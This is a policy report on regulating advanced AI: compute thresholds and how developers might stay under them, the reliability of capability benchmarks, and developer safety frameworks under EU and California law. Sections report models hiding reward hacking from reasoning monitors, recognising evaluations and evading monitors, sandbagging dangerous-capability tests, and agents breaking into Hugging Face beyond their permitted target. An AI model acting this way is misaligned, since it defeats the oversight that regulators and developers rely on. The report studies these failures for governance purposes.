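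Adding this computation to the legal count would be awkward because it depends on how a customer uses the model, which can change from one question to the next. Ord suggests a lower training threshold for models that have been further trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admits that this complicates the rule. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the EU, American and British approaches and found that none of them attached any duty to computation after training.

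### Loopholes, possible and observed

Pistillo and Villalobos list four techniques that could let a developer stay under a threshold without giving up capability. The table combines their estimates of the techniques' effects with the Commission's guidelines on what counts toward the threshold.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Counted in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | About 2% better performance once fine-tuning reaches 14% of the original training | Yes |
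| Reusing a model, as in distillation | Up to about 10 times less training for the same capability | The data a private teacher generates, but not its training |
| Expanding a smaller trained model into a larger one | 20 to 76% less training | Yes, both the original training and the addition |
| More computation at use | 100 to 1,000 times more work per question replaces about 99% of training | No |

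Suppose a company wants a model that would normally take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By distilling it from a stronger model, the company might need only 5 × 10^24, half the European threshold. The stronger model would exceed the threshold, but the company might keep it for internal use. The Commission may still be able to count the two as one model, because its guidelines treat whatever a provider develops after a large pre-training run as the same model. However, the guidelines do not settle whether this includes distilled versions.

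Pistillo and Villalobos propose to close this loophole by multiplying the student's compute by up to ten. They note that the estimates of the savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them, so the correction would overstate some students' compute and understate others'.

The rules for combining models involve a similar choice. Suppose a developer builds one model out of ten existing ones that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, and the new model activates only some of the ten for each token. The Commission adds up their training compute and gets 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, 10^25, since such a model mostly draws on abilities that its parts already had. They conceded that a developer could then hide compute by adding many slightly smaller models to a big one, but had seen no evidence that this would become common.

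Developers routinely use distillation, fine-tuning and extra computation when a model is run, usually because these methods are cheap and work well, so it is hard to tell when they are using them to avoid the threshold. There is no well-documented case of a company keeping a model below 10^25 FLOP to escape the European rules. DeepSeek-V3 is a poor candidate, since it was far below the threshold and American export limits had already given its developer a strong reason to economise on compute. The clearest sign of avoidance would be many models just below the threshold, for example at 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Outsiders would struggle to detect this pattern, because companies rarely publish the compute used to train their leading models, and estimates can be off by 30% or more.

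### Who checks the figure

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to check them. Banks also calculate their own Value-at-Risk, but supervisors can compare it with the banks' daily losses. Regulators have no comparably direct way to check a model's training compute after its release.

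Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for the compute their developers report. This might catch a false report, but it would also flag any developer that had found a better training method, as DeepSeek had. Cloud companies' records would be stronger evidence, but it is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission a right to them, and they don't exist for developers that own their data centres. Protecting whistleblowers is probably the most practical of their proposals, since a large training run involves many people.

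Chips could eventually count the operations used in training. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough to be useful.

Transformer thinks outright lying is unlikely, because a company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be taking a large risk of being caught. That argument is convincing when a company would have to report 10^24 operations for a model that took 10^26. It is weaker near the threshold, where a company needs only a favourable assumption about utilisation or a narrow view of which experiments contributed to the model to stay under it. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to submit itemised, auditable accounts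 with a reason for each omission. They would also add a separate threshold for cost, since buying human-written data costs a lot of money but uses no compute.

### How many models will cross the line

When Pistillo and Villalobos checked at the end of 2024, about 20 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025 there were about 30, and two exceeded 10^26, according to Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

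| Threshold | Models, median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which Kumar and Manning expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used 90% of the training compute. As training compute grows, the largest models move further above a fixed threshold and more of the smaller ones cross it, so each year adds more models above the threshold than the year before.

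A threshold could also be set relative to the largest training run so far, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. In the median forecast, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

The AI Act could cover fewer than 165 models, because some will be available only in China and some image generators may not count as general-purpose. It could also cover more, because the database behind the forecast leaves out less prominent models, and companies that heavily modify someone else's model can become providers themselves. The forecast is sensitive to how many companies train at the largest scale.

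The European Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement of the EU AI Act began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If the unit had to follow 165 models, each staff member would have four or five.

### The argument over raising the threshold

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, and that threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it. By 2025 a model just over the threshold could be far behind the best models, and its provider could reasonably argue that the presumption no longer fitted the definition.

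The Commission can change the number by a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers that the legislation gives it, although Parliament or the national governments can object. The relevant article, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and hardware. This is a much firmer legal basis than the Commission had for the diesel conformity factors. In California, a state department will review the definitions in SB 53 each year, but only the legislature can change them.

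Whether the threshold should rise or fall is less clear. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Erben and colleagues argue for raising it because society may learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous, and because a regulator can examine only a limited number of models. They recommend 10^26, so that the threshold covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with reviews twice a year. Their alternative is to tie the threshold to the frontier, in which case the Commission could set it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run.

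Ball described the dilemma in 2024. If regulators keep raising the threshold, it covers only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller firms soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If they leave it alone, it eventually covers much of the industry. This is a fair criticism of using compute as the only criterion. It applies less in the EU, where the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the rules, if it has the staff to find one.

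A threshold tied to the frontier can also release a model from the rules when the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose the threshold is one tenth of the largest training run. If that run used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 6 × 10^25, and a company's model trained with 10^26 FLOP is covered. If a rival then trains a model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the first company's model is no longer covered. That suits a regulator who wants to study what is new, but it would worry one who thinks the first model was already dangerous. Companies would also have to plan around a number that depends on their rivals' secret training runs, though using the general trend instead of the single largest run would make it steadier.

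France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision, along with a way for providers to contest the presumption. The Commission planned to brief EU governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law.

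Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the European Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were expected to exceed it in the following months. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems and reduced paperwork for smaller companies. In September, a month after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

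## How well AI capability tests measure what a rule needs

A compute threshold can only pick out models for closer examination, which consists largely of capability tests. Developers and outside evaluators run these tests to compare models, advertise them and look for dangerous skills. A legislator who wanted a rule to depend on what a model can do would probably start with one of these tests.

### From tasks to a score

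A capability test, or benchmark, usually works in four steps.

1. The designers write or collect tasks, such as exam questions, faults in real software or puzzle games.
2. The evaluators connect the model to a harness. This software passes the tasks to the model, gives it tools such as a code editor, and controls what it remembers from one step to the next.
3. They decide how much effort to allow, including how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets.
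4. They score the results, by checking answers against a key, running software tests or asking a judge, and then average the scores.

Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to perform its best. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may only have lacked the right tools, instructions or number of attempts. A score is therefore a lower bound on ability.

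The lower bound that a test gives on a model's capability can be far below the truth. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task 2% of the time would fail every trial in more than a third of 50-trial tests. Someone who can make 100 attempts with that model, and can tell when one has worked, would have an 87% chance of succeeding.

Treating a score as a lower bound on ability also assumes that the successes are real. A model that saw the answers during training, or found a way to fool the grader, can score above its true ability. So a score can be too high or too low, and the evaluators may not know which error is larger.

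### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player must work out the controls and the goal, and scores higher by using fewer moves. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with what Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, calls a special test setup. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month. If a law imposed duties on models scoring at least 80%, it would cover GPT-6.2 Astra under the special setup but not the standard one.

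The two setups differ mainly in memory. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, the model keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software summarises old material when the record gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* fully compares the two setups on the previous version of the model, which came out in September.

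| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, provider adapter | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

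The model's weights are the same in all twelve results, which run from 17.5% to 99.9%. By comparison, the test flexibilities that European car makers used lowered the CO2 ratings of the five cars TNO tested by about a fifth. The adapter was cheaper at every level of effort, so its better scores did not come from spending more money. More reasoning did not always help, since in the standard setup the model scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

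A dispute over an earlier model shows why it is difficult to choose a test setup. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official ARC-AGI-3 setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that, with retained reasoning and summarising switched on, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out each company's special settings to keep the comparison fair. It has since decided to publish both results, with labels.

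Both sides were right, because they were answering different questions. A common setup is better for comparing companies, because differences in setup don't affect the results. Finding out what customers can do with a model requires the setup that customers will have. The two kinds of result are also easy to confuse. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised a widely shared comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which came from different setups. With the standard setup for both, the improvement was about eightfold instead of thirteenfold.

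For a rule about danger, even a test with the developer's best setup may understate what a model can do, because other people keep improving the harness after release. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for running AI agents, raised Claude Opus 5's score from an official 30.16% to 99.95% with its own harness. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, got 75.56% from a compressed open model running for nine hours on a single graphics card without internet access. The agents learned from the test games only by saving confirmed rules and reusable scripts to files. Frieder attributes the result to many small choices in design and training, none of them decisive. A regulator could not have predicted this result from the open model's score in a plain setup.

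The developer's incentives depend on how the score is used. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the 99.9% result. If a high score brought legal duties, the company would have reason to prefer the standard setup, and could defend that choice just as well.

### What a benchmark's name promises

ARC-AGI-3 is named partly after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which ARC Prize defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games test some of the abilities this requires, such as exploring, working out goals and planning. But the games have fixed rules and closed goals, and ARC Prize says that a perfect score does not prove that a model is AGI. Whether the games measure what the name suggests is a question of construct validity.

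Low scores can mislead too. GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people can finish. The score partly measured how well the model could play without keeping its reasoning from one move to the next.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About half set out to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining it clearly. More than a quarter relied on convenience sampling, such as reusing questions from existing exams. A mathematics exam that forbids calculators, for instance, uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles harder numbers.

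Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical methods to compare models. On a test of 100 questions, a model that gets 70% right on average will often score between 65% and 75% by chance. If a legal threshold were set at 70%, that model would land on either side of it about equally often, and the regulator would not know this unless the test's designers had reported the uncertainty. Adding questions reduces the variation, as adding road tests did for cars near the nitrogen oxide limit.

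The review covered academic benchmarks, and the companies' private tests for dangerous abilities may be better or worse. It judged how the designers defined and supported their measures, but a vaguely defined test might still predict something useful, as the thigh reading in crash tests did.

### Do the scores forecast anything outside the test?

Crash researchers could compare ratings with deaths. For dangerous AI abilities there are few harms to count, so researchers have to measure something between test scores and actual harm, such as whether a model helps people complete a difficult laboratory task.

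Biology offers the clearest comparison between models' test scores and the practical help they give novices. In the Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of whether leading models make novices more capable in the laboratory. Its 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with the help of the models and the rest with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those without.

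The models may still have helped. So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated success rate 1.4 times as high for the AI group, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A reasonable conclusion is that the test score greatly overstated what beginners would gain in 2025. It may have been a better guide to what trained biologists would gain, which the trial didn't measure. Models have also improved a great deal since then.

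A similar discrepancy appeared in programming. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers did in their own projects. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up by 20%. The models they mostly used could already fix about half or more of the faults in the best-known software benchmark. Programming agents are now far stronger, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools. But it shows that scores can rise without a matching rise in benefit when a benchmark leaves out things such as the time it takes to explain a large project to a model and check its work.

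These studies are expensive and slow. The biology trial ran for a summer, and the models in it were already old when the results were published. A regulator who waited for evidence of predictive validity would usually get it after the models had gone out of use.

### Eight months on the leaderboard

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test in March 2026, when people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. In the standard setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, GPT-6 Astra 62.7% in September and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% in November. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra had in effect finished the test six months after its release. On 96% of levels, it also used fewer moves than the median for people who completed the level, based on ARC Prize's tests of about 500 members of the public.

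The previous test in the series, ARC-AGI-2, stayed difficult for somewhat longer. In December 2025 the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified scored 37.6% on it, and the winner of that year's competition, which limits computing power, scored 24%. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra lists 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. A law that named one of these benchmarks could be out of date before it took effect, while a car test cycle could serve for decades.

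A benchmark is saturated when many models score near the maximum, but it may still be valid. If a rule attached duties to a score of 50% on ExploitBench, the test would still correctly separate models above and below that score after it saturated. But it would no longer show which of two models above the line was more dangerous, or how much more dangerous the next model was. Crash-test star ratings had the same weakness when 98% of cars earned four or five stars, even though the cars were in fact safer.

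SWE-bench Verified had more serious problems. It consists of 500 faults from real software projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies the project's own tests. It is called "Verified" because OpenAI paid programmers in 2024 to screen out unfair tasks from an earlier version. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

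Familiar problems raise the score and faulty tests lower it, so these errors could partly cancel out, as with the old European driving cycle. The average would then look plausible while the scores of individual models meant little. A company whose training data happened to leave out the benchmark would be at a disadvantage unrelated to ability.

### Practising for the test

Developers often discover contamination only after training a model. OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that the organisers of the ARC tests report top scores only on unpublished tasks. Secrecy prevents a model from memorising the answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles.

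Practice of this kind is not necessarily gaming, because a model that learns to explore unfamiliar games may have become better at exploring in general, just as a car that protects its driver in a test also protects the driver on the road. It is unclear how far the improvement extends beyond the tested conditions. IIHS could settle that for cars by crash-testing the other side. An evaluator can do something similar by changing the puzzles in ways that shouldn't matter to someone who understands them, and checking whether the score drops.

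A developer can also choose which results to report. Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, all with a true success rate of 70%, and runs each on 100 fresh questions. The best score will be about 77% by luck alone. If the company publishes only that result, outsiders won't see the other nine, and the reported score will be about seven points above the true rate. If a high score triggered regulatory duties, the company could instead release the variant that scored lowest, at about 63%.

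### A penalty that taught silence

In October 2026 Google reported a small accident that shows how a measure can stop working without anybody trying to defeat it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, in which a model earns a good grade without doing the task, for example by writing code that only passes the tests. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for such shortcuts was applied by mistake to the written reasoning as well as to the solutions.

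*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report. Over the training run, hacking-related words in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. Over the same period, the share of hacks in which the reasoning did not mention the shortcut rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see how this affects a supervisor, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts.

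| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Reading every solution would show that the problem had grown by a quarter and that its hidden part had quadrupled, but counting hacking-related words would make the problem seem to have more than halved.

When Google did a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which makes the cause fairly clear. The evidence comes from one small run that did not feed into any product, and the signs of hacking were a proxy. Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. This keeps the reasoning useful as evidence, but a company under pressure to show a regulator clean transcripts would have a reason to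 start penalising it.

Written reasoning could also become unreliable if models control what appears in it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, and that nobody knew it when Google released the model because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

### When the model recognises the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise an evaluation from its ordinary training, which includes many exam questions, benchmarks and articles about testing AI. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

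In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. When a test was randomly paired with a real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, gave the test a higher estimate 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human comparison group scored 92%. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models could often also tell what the test was for.

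A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently because of it. Some evidence on whether models do comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic reported that one Claude Opus model misbehaved less often when it remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers altered the model's internal activity so that it made fewer such remarks, it misbehaved more, which suggests that some good results depended on the model recognising the test. The effect isn't universal, as Gemini models have sometimes behaved unethically in tests after reasoning explicitly that the scenario was fictional.

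OpenAI's latest results are hard to interpret for this reason. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor in simulated workplace tasks. Their system card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Astra may be better behaved, better at recognizing that a workplace is simulated, or both.

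Another OpenAI test has the same ambiguity. In July 2026 the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could score zero because it respects limits, or because it recognised a scenario based on a widely reported incident and behaves differently elsewhere.

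A model that recognises a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly, and its score would then understate what it can do. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

The comparison with cars is weakest mainly on detection. Contag and colleagues found Volkswagen's device by searching its firmware for pairs of curves that matched a test cycle, but a model has no separate piece of code to find. Researchers can partly make up for this by altering the model's internal activity, if they have identified the right activity. They can also copy the ICCT's method with the Mercedes diesels and change one condition at a time, for instance by making the same task look more or less like a test. A company's innocence would not settle the matter. American law counts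 a device as a defeat device even if nobody meant to cheat, because the air is just as dirty.

### Is the decay inevitable?

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, generalize from the Volkswagen case. Developers could deliberately game tests as Volkswagen did, they write, but models can also adapt to tests without being instructed to. They think AI is unusual because gaming a test no longer requires a human to understand it and design a response, a step at which gaming used to fail. They conclude that every metric decays under enough pressure, so regulators should use several measures that constrain each other, study how each one fails, and give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works.

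Their point about undirected adaptation is the strongest part of the argument, and Google's training run and the Hugging Face break-in both support it. In Google's run, the model hid its shortcuts although nobody wanted it to. METR's investigation of the break-in found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

But a model's weights normally don't change during a test, so Gasser and colleagues overstate the case when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while they are taking it. Frieder's agents learned during their games only by keeping notes. Lasting adaptation comes from training, and people decide what to train on, which grader to use and whether to keep the test tasks out of it. Google's penalty was an accident in a process that its engineers controlled and could correct. Even if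 people no longer design the gaming themselves, they still make decisions that a regulator could require them to record.

The claim that decay is inevitable is also stronger than the evidence. Manufacturers designed cars for crash tests for decades, and drivers of better-rated cars still died less often. Campbell thought the census had largely escaped the problem. GPT-6 Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a near-perfect score on unpublished games, but probably because the model had become much better at such games. Gasser and colleagues acknowledge that some benchmark gains are genuine but list sudden saturation as a sign of decay. A regulator who relied on that list alone might discard a sound test because models had passed it.

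A sunset clause would catch some failures. It would have forced European officials to defend the old driving cycle at regular intervals while fuel records showed the gap widening. But if a test lapses, no threshold remains, so companies that dislike a test would only need to delay its renewal. The dispute over plug-in hybrids suggests they would try. It would be safer to keep the old test in force until its replacement is ready and publish a review in the meantime.

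Any such review needs data from outside the test to compare the scores with. For cars, that data came from fuel cards and death records. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that companies and governments put far more effort into testing AI systems before release than into monitoring them afterwards, and that the field still lacks agreed methods and even common terms for monitoring.

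## How a law can refer to AI capabilities

The EU's AI Act and the American state laws on advanced AI refer to capabilities in three ways, without naming a benchmark or setting a pass mark. A regulator can designate a model after weighing a list of criteria. A developer can define its own danger levels under a code that the regulator accepts. Or the law can require a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it.

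| | Designation (AI Act) | Risk tiers (EU Code of Practice) | Published framework (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the threshold | European Commission, case by case | Developer | Developer |
| Who measures | Developer; the Commission may also test | Developer and usually outside evaluators | Developer |
| Who can change it | Commission | Developer, with a record of changes | Developer, with a published reason |
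| What follows above it | Duties to test, reduce risks and report | More safeguards, or no release | Whatever the framework promises |

### Designation by a regulator

*Article 51*, the European Commission's online edition of the provision as amended in July 2026, puts a model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high impact capabilities". Evaluators are to judge this with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

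For such a decision, the Commission "shall take into account" seven criteria listed in *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, the model's reach in the European market, and its number of registered users. Only reach has a numerical threshold. The Commission presumes a high impact once 10,000 business users in the EU have registered. The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria. The Commission says in its answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

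A developer cannot design a model to fall just short of a list of criteria that have no assigned weights, so bunching is unlikely. But it also cannot predict whether the rule will cover its model, and giving developers that certainty was one of the main reasons for using numbers. A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months if it has new reasons.

The Commission can also add benchmarks to Article 51. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated risk. The biology trial with novices suggests how hard this standard of predictive validity is to meet. The July 2026 text still contains only the compute figure. As of May 2026 the Commission had not designated any model based on the criteria, according to *Anthropic shuts the EU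 out of its most advanced cyber AI model*.

### Danger levels that developers define

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way to comply with the Act's duties. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, and Meta refused. The Code is the most detailed account of what the Commission expects, though following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

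Signatories must set risk tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The tiers must be "defined in terms of model capabilities" and "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. A signatory may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

Each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. A signatory can also update its framework at any time, provided it records how and why and sends the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. Fixing the criteria in advance therefore only partly stops a company from relaxing its standards when a release is due, which is the benefit that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, claims for it. Banks had less freedom with their Value-at-Risk models, because the Basel Committee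 fixed the 99% confidence level and the multiplier.

As in a bank, the people who measure the risk work for the company that profits when the measured risk is low. The Code addresses this mainly by separating roles. A company meets the Code's rule on responsibilities if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk does not also run research or products.

The Code also contains a small benchmark threshold of its own. A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than an earlier model the company itself approved on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and if the company knows of no other reason for concern. The company then doesn't have to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of its assessment, which gives it a reason to want low scores. The Code requires well-run tests and a wide allowance for error, which limits how much a company could gain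 from a weak test setup.

### One model on the European route

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and expects it to be good at hacking.

1. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 52*. It may argue at the same time that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk. This company doesn't try.

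2. Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before release, it settles its framework. It defines tier 1 for cyberattacks as speeding up a skilled attacker, and tier 2 as breaking into a defended company network without help. It decides not to release a tier 2 model to the public without extra safeguards.

3. During training it runs quick tests at points it has chosen in advance, such as every doubling of compute.

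4. Before release it carries out a full assessment. The testers must get at least as much out of the model as the attackers it is worried about could. Outside evaluators test it as well. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

5. The model breaks into 2 of 10 simulated networks. The company allows for error and treats it as tier 2. It restricts the hacking functions to vetted customers and repeats the assessment.

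6. By the day of release it gives the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that conclusion. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, after an interim one.

7. It updates the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable and still changing. If the model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to report it.

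The model does not need the Commission's approval first, whereas a car needs type approval before it can be sold. The Commission acts afterwards. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

### Promises with legal force

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes the thresholds they use to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state does not set the thresholds or measure the models. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. A developer that violates its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law also relies on published frameworks.

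Such a law turns a voluntary promise into a duty, which discourages companies from quietly abandoning it. It also makes ambitious promises riskier than vague ones. A car maker that set its own emissions limit and was fined only for exceeding it would choose a limit higher than 80 milligrams. Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditors only check whether a company kept its promises, they will not identify promises that were too weak.

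### What companies have written and rewritten

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the frameworks in force in November 2025. Three of them described the danger from biological weapons like this:

| Framework | Threshold, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | The model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use such weapons |
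| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | The model could meaningfully help novices to create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | The model could help people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm |

All three thresholds are about helping fairly unskilled people, and none contains a number. Words such as "significantly" leave most of the decision to whoever interprets the tests. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent in July. Both companies were cautious, but the wording of the thresholds would not have forced them to be.

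The frameworks have also moved in opposite directions. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and said it would deal with it through other policies. Five months later, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The Code of Practice, published between these changes, requires tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI needs them in Europe whatever its global framework covers. OpenAI's 2025 framework also let it relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

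Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The company argued that the result could be less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. That uncertainty is a serious problem for any law that relies on such thresholds, including one written by a regulator.

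The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a common standard for risk tiers, with numbers for expected harm where possible, as in aviation and nuclear safety. Those industries have decades of accident records and AI developers have almost none, so the proposal calls for systematic qualitative analysis where reliable numbers aren't available. The standard would still let outsiders compare two companies' thresholds, which is difficult now.

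### Where to draw the line

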